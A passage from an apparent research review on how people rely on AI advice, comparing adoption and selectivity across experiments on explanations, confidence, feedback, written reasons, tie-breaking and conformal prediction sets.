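People switched much less often in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalyzed, mostly keeping their own answer when the model disagreed. The table compares the figures from those datasets with those from three experiments that counted matching answers. The used-car figures come from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* and cover participants who saw only the model's advice.

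| Experiment | What counts as adoption | Right suggestions adopted | Wrong suggestions adopted | Selectivity in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans (Jakubik and colleagues) | Final answer matches | 81.6% | 64.9% | 17 |
| Puzzles (Shaw and Nave) | Final answer matches, chat opened | 92.7% | 79.8% | 13 |
| Used cars (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*) | Final answer matches | 67.8% | 56.2% | 12 |
| Ten datasets (Berger and colleagues) | Person switches after disagreeing | 34% | 20% | 14 |

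Adoption of right suggestions ranges from 34% to 93% across the rows, but selectivity ranges only from 12 to 17 points. The rows are not strictly comparable, because only the last one excludes answers that people would have given anyway. Including those answers often inflates selectivity, but it lowers selectivity when the model's wrong answer is a common human mistake, as in the puzzles.

### Showing people more than the answer

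An answer alone gives people little to judge it by, so designers often add an explanation of how the model reached it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested whether such explanations help. The 240 participants, in Germany and Austria, had experience buying or evaluating used cars but were not professional dealers. Each saw the photographs, specifications and asking price of 16 cars and judged whether each price was reasonable or too high. Three automotive experts had determined the right answers.

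The advice came from GPT-5.1, another OpenAI model. The researchers queried it three times about each car, once with the photographs, once with the specifications and once with both. The answer based on both served as the overall advice. One group of participants saw only this advice. A second group also saw the two separate assessments. A third saw the overall advice with a written explanation, and a fourth saw all three assessments, each with its own explanation. Participants saw the advice before giving any answer of their own, so the experiment measured adoption rates, not switch rates.

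The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time, both when the two separate assessments agreed and when they disagreed. Agreement between the assessments therefore did not indicate whether the advice was right.

| What participants saw | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted | Selectivity in points | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 12 | 61.8% |
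| Advice and separate assessments | 72.1% | 63.8% | 8 | 63.1% |
| Advice and explanation | 71.8% | 60.0% | 12 | 63.9% |
| All assessments, each explained | 77.4% | 64.6% | 13 | 66.9% |

People adopted right advice 67.8% of the time with the simplest display and 77.4% with the fullest. They successfully overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time with the simplest display and 35.4% with the fullest. With the fullest display, people were more willing to follow the model but hardly any better at telling when it was right.

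Accuracy still rose by 5.1 points, because most of the advice was right. Participants with the fullest display adopted 9.2 points more of the advice. If a model is right three times out of four, adopting 9.2 points more of its advice, right and wrong alike, raises accuracy by 4.6 points, which is nearly the whole gain. All four groups would have been more accurate if they had followed the model every time.

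The effects of the individual additions are less certain. Accuracy averaged 2.2 points higher when people saw the separate assessments, but this difference could be due to chance. The experiment was large enough to reliably detect only average effects of 3.7 points or more.

The fuller displays did not make people more selective. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* suggests this was because the added material described how the model had reached its advice and gave no new evidence about the car. Someone who doubts that a price is fair learns little from seeing that the model also rated it fair from the photographs alone. The paper cites a finding by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues that people who could see a model's workings were less likely to notice its large errors.

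Participants also seem to have treated agreement as confirmation. When the two separate assessments agreed, showing them led participants to adopt right advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) and override wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). But both assessments came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent appraisers would be.

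Showing participants when the assessments disagreed made almost no difference, though it could have warned them about wrong advice. When the disagreement was visible, they adopted 69.4% of right advice and overrode 46.7% of wrong advice, compared with 68.8% and 46.2% when it was hidden. The display didn't show how disagreement related to the advice's reliability, and each explanation covered only its own assessment. Participants also never learned whether their answers were right, so they couldn't learn from experience whether disagreement mattered. The researchers didn't record whether participants looked at the separate assessments, so some may not have.

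Disagreement did not predict errors in this experiment, so participants lost nothing by ignoring it. The same display might work better in a system where disagreement does predict errors. The paper proposes showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and explaining the conflict.

In some tasks, explanations do seem to help people catch errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 university students ten logic questions from the US law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 was right on six of them. Students who saw only its answer chose that answer on 62.5% of the questions it got right, and found the right answer on 27.5% of the questions it got wrong. With an explanation written by the model, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. Students' overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the model's 60%.

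Explanations written by human experts helped less, with figures of 68.3% and 36.2%. Showing the model's probability for each option gave 55.0% and 35.0%. The probabilities may have been of little use because the model often gave very high ones to wrong answers.

Cohen and colleagues did not find the same benefit with visual puzzles, in which 100 students picked the missing panel from a grid of shapes. The model was again right on six of ten. Students who saw its written explanation chose its answer on 84.2% of the puzzles it got right, but found the right answer on 16.2% of those it got wrong. For students who saw probabilities, the figures were 75.8% and 37.5%. These differences could be due to chance, as could the differences in accuracy among the groups with AI help. All of those groups did far better than students without help, who solved 24.6%.

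One possible reason for the contrast is that readers can check an explanation of a verbal argument line by line against the question. With a visual puzzle, they first have to translate the explanation back into shapes, and with a car's price, they need market knowledge they may lack. Cohen and colleagues caution that their two tasks also differed in the model used and the quality of the explanations, so they can't isolate the cause. Each group also had only 20 students.

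### Confidence

People who doubt their own answer are more likely to take the model's. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students worked on the same kind of visual puzzle. They chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, then could revise both after seeing the model's answer and again after seeing an explanation. The researchers analyzed the 206 cases in which the student's first answer differed from the model's.

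Students switched to the model's answer 81.8% of the time when they had rated their confidence at 1, and 35.9% of the time when they had rated it at 5. After adjusting for whether the student and the model were right, each extra point of confidence lowered the odds of switching by about 42%. The sample was small, averaging about 41 cases per confidence level, with several cases from each student, and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. The direction of the effect is therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

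*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022), a much larger earlier study, found an effect in the same direction. More than 1,100 crowdworkers answered questions on a sliding scale, saw advice, and answered again. In the main experiments, they moved the slider in 34.0% to 54.5% of cases when the advice was labeled as coming from AI, depending on the task. These percentages include people who agreed with the advice and became more certain, so they don't measure how often people switched answers. People moved the slider more often when they were less sure of their first answer or thought the source of the advice was good at the task. In another experiment, with 37 dermatologists, AI advice changed 29.7% of answers, and more experienced doctors changed theirs less often.

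Switching when in doubt helps only if people are wrong more often when they feel unsure. A student who is equally confident in right and wrong answers will reject good and bad suggestions alike. The rates of 81.8% and 35.9% combine right and wrong suggestions, so they do not show whether confidence led the students to better decisions.

AI help can also make people's confidence a worse guide to whether they are right. In the first experiment by Shaw and Nave, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for people without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In a later experiment, which asked for a rating after every puzzle, a rating ten points higher was associated with 22% higher odds of being right. But people were about as confident on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong as on puzzles where it was right.

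Explanations had a similar effect on the 27 students. Seeing the model's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% and left their confidence almost unchanged. Seeing the explanation then raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81, but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%.

Most experiments force people to give an answer, so they can't show whether advice makes people less willing to say they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that it did, even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. The researchers chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong, so it is still unknown whether the effect is as strong when the advice is usually right. If it is, some people who adopt a wrong suggestion might otherwise have said they didn't know, rather than answered correctly, and comparing only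 right and wrong answers would not reveal this.

### Feedback, rewards and written reasons

Shaw and Nave tested in two further experiments whether circumstances change how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. In one, 485 people solved the puzzles with either no time limit or 30 seconds per puzzle. On puzzles without the chatbot, time pressure lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who opened the chat, it lowered adoption of right answers from 80.3% to 67.4% and adoption of wrong answers from 74.6% to 72.3%. The larger drop for right answers could be due to chance, so the experiment does not establish that time pressure makes people less selective.

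Rewards and feedback had a much clearer effect. In the other experiment, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and were told after each puzzle whether they were right. The rest got neither rewards nor feedback. The rates below again cover only puzzles where people opened the chat.

| Condition | Right answers adopted | Wrong answers adopted | Selectivity in points |
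|---|---|---|---|
| No reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 8 |
| Reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 35 |

People rejected more than twice as many of the chatbot's wrong answers and adopted slightly more of its right ones. General distrust of the chatbot can't explain this, because it would have lowered adoption of the right answers too.

Some of the improvement probably came from people solving the puzzles better. Without the chatbot, people who got rewards and feedback were right 64.2% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the others. Someone who has worked out that the ball costs 5 cents will easily spot that 10 cents is wrong. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the feedback, which showed people that the chatbot made mistakes. Even with rewards and feedback, people adopted more than half of its wrong answers.

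Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test or who said they enjoyed thinking hard were less likely to follow them.

Few people learn right away whether each of their decisions was correct, so feedback of this kind is often impossible outside a laboratory. Asking for reasons is easier to arrange. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested it in a data science course at a US university. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for analyzing educational data. GPT-4.1 then made eight suggestions for improving each draft, and the researchers had instructed it to make four of them flawed:

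- an invented or misapplied theory, with fictitious references;
- an irrelevant source of data;
- an illogical interpretation of the possible results;
- a structure unsuited to a proposal.

One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion. Another group of 64 also had to write a brief reason for each acceptance or rejection. The first group accepted 81% of the sound suggestions and 65% of the flawed ones, while the second accepted 86% of the sound ones and 41% of the flawed ones. Selectivity, the gap between these two rates, was 16 points in the first group and 45 in the second, mostly because the second group rejected more of the flawed suggestions. The small difference in how many sound suggestions the groups accepted could be due to chance.

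These adoption rates are closer to a measure of influence than the rates for quiz questions are, because a student is very unlikely to come up with the same fictitious theory as the model independently. Agreement that a price is too high, for example, could easily arise without any influence.

Making students decide on each suggestion separately was not enough to make them selective. In a third group, 62 students could accept everything at once, as in many commercial writing tools, and 32.3% did so. Among students who had to decide one by one without giving reasons, 30.8% accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 15.6% of those who gave reasons.

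Students often gave weak reasons for accepting or rejecting suggestions. Those who accepted flawed suggestions wrote things like "worth adding". Many who rejected the invented theory had not noticed that it was invented. In 24 rejections, students said the theory contradicted their proposal or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of those gave no other reason. Only 14 rejections mentioned a factual problem. A student who rejects a theory just because it contradicts the proposal may also reject a sound counterargument.

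Writing reasons may have helped students in ways other than making them examine their reasoning. It takes time, and the request may hint that some suggestions are bad. Tao and colleagues doubt that the hint explains the whole benefit, because it would probably have made students suspicious of sound suggestions too. To control for time, they propose comparing the task of writing reasons with a writing task of the same length that involves no evaluation.

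Requiring reasons helps more when more suggestions are flawed. Half were flawed in this study, far more than students would normally see. At that rate, a 24-point drop in acceptance of flawed suggestions prevents 12 bad acceptances per 100 suggestions. If a tenth were flawed and the effect stayed the same, it would prevent only 2.4. Students also took longer when they had to give reasons. Among those who did not accept every suggestion, the median time for all eight decisions rose from about two minutes to about five.

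Writing reasons may also help some students more than others. Those who recognized that the theory was invented often drew on what they already knew about learning. A student without that knowledge can write a reason for every decision and still have no way to spot the error. Tao and colleagues could not test this because they collected no data on prior knowledge.

### Settling disagreements without advice

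Rewards and written reasons are meant to help people judge advice better. In the tie-breaking procedure that Berger and colleagues studied, a second person settles a disagreement without having seen either answer, so nobody has to judge advice.

Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on more than 41,000 existing judgments by 1,229 people, in tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting manipulated videos and predicting re-arrest. They paired people who had judged the same case without AI help and used the second person's answer whenever the first person disagreed with the model. They compared the results with those of people who had received the model's advice.

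Tie-breaking was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. It was 10.4 points more accurate when the model was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the model was wrong. Because the model was right in 77% of cases, the gains outweighed the losses.

To explain the difference, Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory, which separates discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, from bias, a tendency to accept or reject advice whatever its quality. Applying the standard formulas to the overall acceptance rates gives a discrimination score of about 0.43 for people who received advice and 0.48 for tie-breakers, where zero would mean accepting right and wrong answers equally often. The bias scores differ much more, at 0.63 toward rejecting the model's answer for people who received advice and 0.31 toward accepting it for tie-breakers. Tie-breaking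 therefore works around poor discrimination without improving it much, because tie-breakers have no first answer to defend.

Adding explanations to the advice did not reliably close the gap. Four of the datasets included some form of explanation, across 16 conditions. Tie-breaking was more accurate in 11 of these, about equally accurate in two and less accurate in three. Across the datasets, Berger and colleagues found no consistent sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

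All three conditions in which tie-breaking did worse involved spotting fake hotel reviews. The model was right 87% of the time on that task, while people without help were right 51%, barely better than chance. If everyone's errors were independent, tie-breaking with those accuracies would be right about 70% of the time, compared with 87% for following the model every time.

How much tie-breaking helps also depends on how accurate both people are. In the five datasets where the same people had worked with and without advice, the least accurate third gained the most from tie-breaking, which beat advice by an average of 8 points for them and 1.9 points for the most accurate third. But when the tie-breaker came from the least accurate third, people at every level did worse than with advice. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the best experts for tie-breaking, since only a minority of cases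 need it.

All of these results come from recombining old answers, and the people used as tie-breakers did not know that anyone had disagreed. In a clinic, a senior doctor who sees only disputed cases would know that a colleague and the model had disagreed, and might judge those cases differently.

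## Do people answer from the set of options a model gives them?

People who see a set of possible answers almost always choose one of them. In the randomized trial by Cresswell and colleagues, 92% to 99% of final answers came from the set. But people would have given many of those answers without seeing the set, so the adoption rate alone doesn't show how much they relied on it. A second experiment, with longer sets and distorted photographs, gives some idea of what people do when a model's suggestions get worse.

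### Three tasks and three kinds of help

The trial's 450 participants, recruited online, each worked on one of three tasks. None of the tasks required special knowledge:

- **Photographs** (from a dataset called ObjectNet). People glimpsed a common object and chose one of twenty labels.
- **Emotions** (GoEmotions). People read a comment from the website Reddit and chose one of ten categories, such as gratitude, annoyance or curiosity.
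- **Names** (Few-NERD). People read a sentence from Wikipedia with one name highlighted and chose which of twenty kinds of thing it referred to, such as an athlete, a political party or a body of water.

In each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw top-3 sets and 50 saw conformal sets. In one example from the emotion task, a commenter agreed with someone and hoped they were okay. The conformal set listed admiration, approval and optimism, and the right answer was optimism.

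Participants first practiced on 20 examples, then answered 50 test questions, or 100 in the photograph task, with no time limit. They earned a flat payment plus a bonus for right answers, and saw the correct answer after each response. They could choose any label, whether or not it was in the set.

Both groups with help also saw the stated coverage of their sets, which was 94% for photographs, 92% for emotions and 98% for names. The screen presented this figure as the probability that the correct answer was among the labels shown, although it was an average over many sets.

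### Accuracy and speed

The p-value in the table for each comparison of accuracy is the probability of a difference at least that large if the two kinds of help were equally good. The effect size, in brackets, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much participants in the same group vary. The effect sizes are approximate, calculated from the p-values and the group size of 50.

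| Comparison | Photographs | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-3 sets against no help | p = 0.1 (0.25) | p = 0.00005 (0.8) | p = 0.003 (0.55) |
| Conformal sets against no help | p = 0.00005 (0.8) | p = 0.000000005 (1.25) | p = 0.00000003 (1.15) |
| Conformal sets against top-3 sets | p = 0.01 (0.45) | p = 0.02 (0.4) | p = 0.0008 (0.65) |

Conformal sets made people more accurate than top-3 sets did in all three tasks. In the emotion task, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with top-3 sets. The p-values imply that people without help were right about 48% of the time.

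These tests are one-sided, so they can detect differences only in the direction the researchers expected. Doubling the p-values gives the stricter two-sided test, and the advantage of conformal sets over top-3 sets is still significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers registered their plan in advance but departed from it twice. They used a simpler statistical test than planned, and they replaced a dataset of Twitter posts with the name task because many of the posts were not in English. The name task produced the clearest advantage over top-3 sets, but the differences in the two original tasks were in the same direction.

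Cresswell and colleagues credit the advantage to conformal sets being smaller on average and to their size showing how uncertain the model is. The trial can't separate these two effects, because a conformal set is small precisely when the model is confident. Higher coverage can't explain the result, since the top-3 sets contained the right label slightly more often than the conformal sets did.

People were more accurate than the model alone in only one of the three tasks. In the photograph task, all three groups did better than the model's first choice, which was right 83.3% of the time, so the group with conformal sets achieved complementarity. In the other two tasks, the model's first choice was more accurate than any of the groups. For emotions, it was right 67.2% of the time, eight percentage points more than people with conformal sets. Those people could not have copied it, because the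 display hid which label the model ranked first.

In an exploratory breakdown, the photograph results also varied by object. The model was weak at recognizing bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and cellphones, and its sets of options tended to make people less accurate on these objects than they were without help. The model was better than people at recognizing backpacks, books, bottle openers, candles and sandals, and people who saw its sets sometimes did better on these objects than either the model or people alone.

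The sets did not consistently make people faster. On average, people responded fastest with conformal sets in the photograph and name tasks, but fastest without help in the emotion task. The differences were statistically clear only in the name task, where people were faster with conformal sets than with no help (p = 0.00006) or with top-3 sets (p = 0.00004). All other comparisons had p-values of 0.1 or more.

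### How closely adoption followed coverage

The next table compares adoption rates with two kinds of coverage. Stated coverage is the figure participants saw, which came from the calibration data. Actual coverage is how often the sets contained the right label on the test data.

| Task | Stated coverage | Conformal sets: actual coverage | Conformal sets: adoption | Top-3 sets: actual coverage | Top-3 sets: adoption |
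|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 94% | 94.1% | 95% | 95.0% | 97% |
| Emotions | 92% | 91.8% | 92% | 94.4% | 94% |
| Names | 98% | 98.2% | 99% | 98.3% | 99% |

With conformal sets, adoption was within about one point of stated coverage in every task. With top-3 sets, it was one to three points higher. Cresswell and colleagues call reliance on top-3 sets higher than expected and link it to the sets' larger average size. People may also rely too much on top-3 sets because, unlike with conformal sets, the size of the set doesn't indicate when to trust it.

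Much of the contrast disappears when we compare adoption with actual coverage, which is how often the sets contained the right answer. In the emotion task, the adoption rate for top-3 sets was two points above the stated coverage but slightly below the actual coverage. In the names task, adoption was about one point above actual coverage for both kinds of set. A difference remains only in the photograph task, where adoption was two points above actual coverage for top-3 sets and one point above for conformal sets.

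Cresswell and colleagues did not test these small differences in adoption rates or claim that they were significant, and the rates were not part of the registered analysis. Each rate comes from several thousand answers but only 50 people, so a few participants who often ignored the sets could shift it by a point.

People's adoption rate can also match coverage even when they can't tell which sets to trust. Suppose that coverage and adoption are both 92%. In every 100 decisions, eight sets miss the right answer and the person answers from outside the set eight times. If the person can tell which sets are wrong, these are the same eight decisions. A person who has no idea which sets are wrong will, on average, reject a set that contained the right answer in more than seven of those eight outside answers, and would do better to answer from the set every time.

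To tell these cases apart, we would need separate adoption rates for sets that contained the right answer and sets that didn't. The published averages do show that people made more errors by choosing a wrong label from the set than by answering outside it. With conformal sets in the emotion task, 92% of answers came from the set but only 59.1% of all answers were right, so at least a third of the answers taken from the set were wrong.

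### Answers that would have been in the set anyway

In the photograph task, people without help were right more than 83.3% of the time, and the conformal sets contained the right label 94.1% of the time. Even if people recognized every photograph whose set missed the right label, at least 77% of unaided answers would have been in the set. The true figure is probably higher, because people's wrong answers can also be in the set, and because unaided accuracy fell as the model's sets grew, which means that the photographs that were hard for people tended to be hard for the model too. Answers that people would have given without help can therefore account for most of the 95% adoption rate.

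The overlap could be much smaller for emotions. If people are right 48% of the time without help, the same calculation shows only that at least 40% of their unaided answers would have been in the set. The large gain in accuracy also shows that the sets changed many answers in this task.

The control group could provide a baseline for estimating how many people answer from the set because they saw it. The baseline would be the share of unaided answers that are in the set the model would have shown. Cresswell and colleagues already sorted the control group's answers by the size of the hidden conformal set, to compare accuracy on easy and hard questions, so calculating this share would require no new participants.

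Suppose that in the photograph task, 85% of the answers people give without seeing any sets are in the conformal sets anyway, and 91% are in the top-3 sets, which are longer. These baselines are invented, but they fit the published figures. Showing the sets would then have raised adoption by ten points for conformal sets, from 85% to 95%, and by six points for top-3 sets, from 91% to 97%. If seeing a set never made anyone switch to an answer outside it, two thirds of the answers that would otherwise have been outside would have moved inside, for both kinds of set. The higher adoption of top-3 sets would then come entirely from their length rather than from misplaced trust.

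The comparison should separate sets that contain the right answer from sets that miss it. If people choose an option from a wrong set much more often when they can see the set, the sets are causing over-reliance. The estimate would be rough, because wrong sets were rare. In the groups with conformal sets, the set was wrong for roughly 300 of the 5,000 answers about photographs, 200 of the 2,500 about emotions and only 45 of the 2,500 about names.

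A baseline is still needed even when coverage varies within one task. In a follow-up with a weaker model, Cresswell and colleagues again found adoption close to coverage. But if fewer sets contain the right label, the right answers people would give on their own are in the set less often, so adoption would fall even if everyone ignored the model.

### When the model's suggestions get worse

The sets in the trial were as reliable as participants were told on screen, so the trial can't show how people react when suggestions become less reliable. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, tested this by adding artificial snow, frost or one of three kinds of blur to photographs, each at maximum strength. The distorted images were out-of-distribution, meaning they differed from the images used to train and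 calibrate the model.

The experiment had 599 valid participants in the United States, split among four displays:

- no predictions;
- the model's likeliest label, with its score (top-1);
- its ten likeliest labels, with their scores (top-10);
- a conformal set with a target coverage of 95%, ordered from most to least likely.

There were 1,000 possible labels, too many to show at once, so participants could type a word or browse a tree of categories to find a label that wasn't shown. Each person labeled 4 ordinary and 12 distorted images. The researchers chose equal numbers of images that were easy and hard for the model, and equal numbers with smaller and larger conformal sets. Participants earned $4 plus 25 cents for each correct label.

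The table shows how often each display contained the right label and how accurate people were. Both combined columns list the figures in the order top-1, top-10, conformal.

| Images | Average conformal set size | Display contained the right label | Accuracy without predictions | Accuracy with each display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all | 20 | 73% / 98% / 95% | 53% | 74% / 76% / 73% |
| Distorted, all | 39 | 52% / 70% / 95% | 38% | 59% / 59% / 63% |
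| Distorted, hard, smaller sets | 30 | 0% / 60% / 90% | 24% | 17% / 36% / 45% |
| Distorted, hard, larger sets | 91 | 10% / 20% / 90% | 52% | 41% / 30% / 51% |

All three displays helped on average. Conformal sets did no better than the simpler displays on ordinary images but had a small advantage on distorted ones. That advantage came from the hard images, where conformal sets became long enough to include the right label, which the other displays usually left out.

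For distorted images that were still easy for the model, every display included the right label, but people didn't always choose it. They were right 89.6% of the time with a single suggestion (top-1), 85.7% with top-10 and 79.5% with conformal sets.

People were less accurate with bad suggestions than with none. On the hard distorted images with smaller conformal sets, the top-1 label was always wrong, and people who saw it were right 17% of the time, compared with 24% for people without predictions. On the hard distorted images with larger sets, the top-10 list contained the right label only 20% of the time, and people who saw it were 22 points less accurate than those without predictions. Conformal sets averaging 91 labels neither helped nor hurt accuracy.

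### Did people stop relying on bad suggestions?

Zhang and colleagues reported how many participants took every one of their answers from the display, not the adoption rate for individual answers. For ordinary images, about 39% of people with top-1 did so, compared with 95% with top-10 and 90% with conformal sets. For distorted images, the figures were 3%, 25% and 48%, respectively.

These figures exaggerate the fall in reliance because there were three times as many distorted images as ordinary ones. Someone with a 95% chance of taking each answer from the display would do so for all four ordinary images 81% of the time, but for all twelve distorted images only 54% of the time. We can estimate adoption rates from the counts if we assume that every answer given with a particular display had the same chance of coming from it.

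| Display | Ordinary: contained the right label | Ordinary: estimated adoption | Distorted: contained the right label | Distorted: estimated adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | 73% | 79% | 52% | 75% |
| Top-10 | 98% | 99% | 70% | 89% |
| Conformal set | 95% | 97% | 95% | 94% |

People relied less on the simpler displays when these got worse, but their reliance fell much less than the displays' quality. For distorted images, the top-10 list contained the right label 28 percentage points less often, while estimated adoption fell by only ten points. These estimates are rough, since people and images surely differed, and adopting suggestions more often than the display includes the right label doesn't prove over-reliance. But people who saw no predictions did better on some of these images, which is hard to explain unless bad suggestions led people away from right answers.

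Reliance on conformal sets barely changed, but their coverage barely changed either, so the experiment can't show whether people would notice if coverage fell below the stated level. Jessica Hullman, one of the experiment's four authors, wrote in a blog post that ideally they would have tested sets whose stated coverage was false. The researchers would have had to handpick images to make the conformal sets fail as badly as the top-1 labels did. Conformal coverage was about 80% across all the distorted images they generated, so coverage was higher on the images participants saw than it would have been on a random selection.

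People also used the displays in ways that an adoption rate doesn't capture. Clicking a predicted label opened its place in the category tree, so a wrong suggestion could lead to a related right answer. For hard ordinary images with smaller conformal sets, people with top-1 were about as accurate as people without predictions, but their labels were closer to the right one in the tree, an average of 1.8 steps away compared with 2.4.

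When asked about their strategies, about 39% of people given conformal sets described looking at the predictions first and then judging them. Another 23% said they formed their own idea first and then checked whether it matched a prediction. Only about 1% relied entirely on their own judgment because they found the predictions inaccurate or useless. People use the set to narrow their choice in the first strategy and to confirm an answer in the second. Partly because of such differences, Hullman and colleagues argue that the link between a coverage guarantee and better decisions is unclear, because it depends on people's goals and strategies.

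Participants were poor judges of how much the displays helped them. When asked what they would pay to use the same display for another 16 images, people with conformal sets offered $1.78 on average, although the sets had raised their expected bonus by only about $0.98. People with top-10 lists offered $1.84 for a gain of $0.88. These offers were noisy, and the differences among displays were small.

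### Why the two experiments differ

Cresswell and colleagues found a clear advantage for conformal sets over top-3 sets, while Zhang and colleagues found an advantage over top-10 lists mainly on hard images. The most obvious difference between the experiments is the length of the conformal sets. In the first, they averaged 1.7 to 2.5 labels, so they were usually shorter than the top-3 sets. In the second, they averaged about 20 labels for ordinary images and 39 for distorted ones, so they were often much longer than the top-10 lists.

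Long sets are a problem only for people who can't easily spot the right label. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* describes an expert verifier, who picks the right label whenever the set contains it, and a random guesser, who picks a label from the set at random. An expert verifier would have been right for 90% of the hard distorted images with larger sets. A random guesser would have been right for about 2% at most, because each set had more than 40 labels. People shown these sets were right 51% of the time, no more often than people without a list.

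Zhang and colleagues deliberately included many hard images and large sets, so people saw longer sets than they would in ordinary use. In their full collection of ordinary images, 56% of the conformal sets had at most one label, but such images had less weight in the experiment. Cresswell and colleagues drew their test questions at random from each label, so people saw conformal sets of typical sizes.

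People also did worse with conformal sets than with top-10 lists on easy distorted images where the sets averaged only five labels, so length can't explain the whole difference. The scores may have mattered too. Top-10 lists came with a score for each label, so people could see which label the model rated highest and by how much. In the first experiment, the top-3 sets had neither scores nor a ranking, so only the size of a conformal set showed how confident the model was about a particular question. That experiment therefore compared a display that showed uncertainty with one that didn't, while the second compared different ways of showing it.

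Coverage, or how often a set contains the right label, differed too. Cresswell and colleagues made it nearly equal for both kinds of set, so the advantage they found must come from something other than coverage. On the hard distorted images, conformal sets contained the right label 90% of the time, and top-10 lists 60% or 20% of the time. Those results therefore don't separate any benefit of showing uncertainty from the benefit of having the right answer on the list.

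Finally, people in the first experiment had a better chance to learn how far to trust the sets. After 20 practice questions, they answered 50 or 100 more and saw the right answer after each one. All their questions came from the same kind of data. People in the second experiment labeled only 16 images, some ordinary and some distorted, and the model's reliability varied widely across them. Their earnings appeared on the screen as they worked, which may have hinted at whether a label was right, but 16 images gave them little chance to learn when a display was likely to fail. Choosing a label outside the display also took more effort, because they had to search among 1,000 labels instead of picking another from a short list already on the screen.

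## What happens when people must choose from the options offered?

When people must answer from a prediction set, the adoption rate is 100%, whatever they think of the set. In a large experiment with noisy photographs, people were more accurate under this rule than when they could answer outside the set. But the rule guarantees a wrong answer whenever the set omits the right one. In an experiment with simulated drones, people also felt less in control of their work when they had only one action to choose.

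### The trade-off between short and long sets

If everyone answers from the set, accuracy is coverage (how often the set contains the right answer) multiplied by how often people pick the right answer when it is there. Shorter sets make picking easier, but they omit the right answer more often.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, looked for the best compromise in a task with 16 possible labels. Their model's first choice was right 84.8% of the time, and people without help were right 76.0% of the time. These figures are the first and last rows of the table below. The middle rows are invented to show how a compromise could be more accurate than either.

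| Labels in the set | Coverage | Right picks when the set contains the right label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model's first choice | 84.8% | 100% | 84.8% |
| A few | 95% | 96% | 91.2% |
| Many | 99% | 86% | 85.1% |
| All 16 | 100% | 76.0% | 76.0% |

The set can range from a single option, which amounts to always following the model, to every option, which amounts to working alone. The best set size is therefore at least as accurate on average as either extreme, if the designers identify it correctly and new cases resemble the old ones.

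The main argument for requiring people to choose from the set is that they no longer need to know when to trust it. The designers control how often the set misleads people, because they choose its coverage. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compare this to the automated systems that prevent pilots from taking certain actions in flight.

### Strict and lenient versions

The experiment used 1,200 photographs from categories such as cat, truck and oven, with enough visual noise to make them hard to recognize. For each photograph, the model ranked the 16 labels from most to least likely. This gave 16 possible sets: the top label alone, the top two, and so on up to all 16.

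Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez collected answers for every combination of a photograph and one of its sets, 19,200 in all. The 2,751 participants, recruited online, gave 194,407 answers, about 71 per person and ten per combination. The researchers could then calculate how accurate people would be at any coverage level by looking up the answers for the sets that level would produce.

In the strict version, people could choose only from the labels in the set. In the lenient version, they were encouraged to do the same but could select "Other" to pick any remaining label. If no label passed the threshold, the set was empty, and people in both versions could choose from all 16.

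People were more accurate with the strict version at every coverage level that Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez considered competitive. At very low coverage, people were equally accurate with both versions, because the sets were often empty and people could then choose freely in either one.

A simulation in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, based on the mistakes people make without help on photographs with the same amount of noise, gives a rough idea of how much strict sets can help. The simulated people were right 77.1% of the time alone and 91.9% of the time when they had to choose from the best conformal sets. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) compared this kind of simulation with real answers from the strict version. The accuracies did not match exactly, but they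 rose and fell together as the sets changed.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez say the lenient version did worse because, as mentioned earlier, people found the right label outside the set less often than they chose a wrong label when the set contained the right one.

This count fits the result but doesn't fully explain it, because it includes people who picked a wrong label from inside the set, a mistake they could also have made in the strict version. To isolate the effect of the "Other" option, we would need to compare the right answers people lose by leaving sets that contain the correct label with those they gain by leaving sets that don't.

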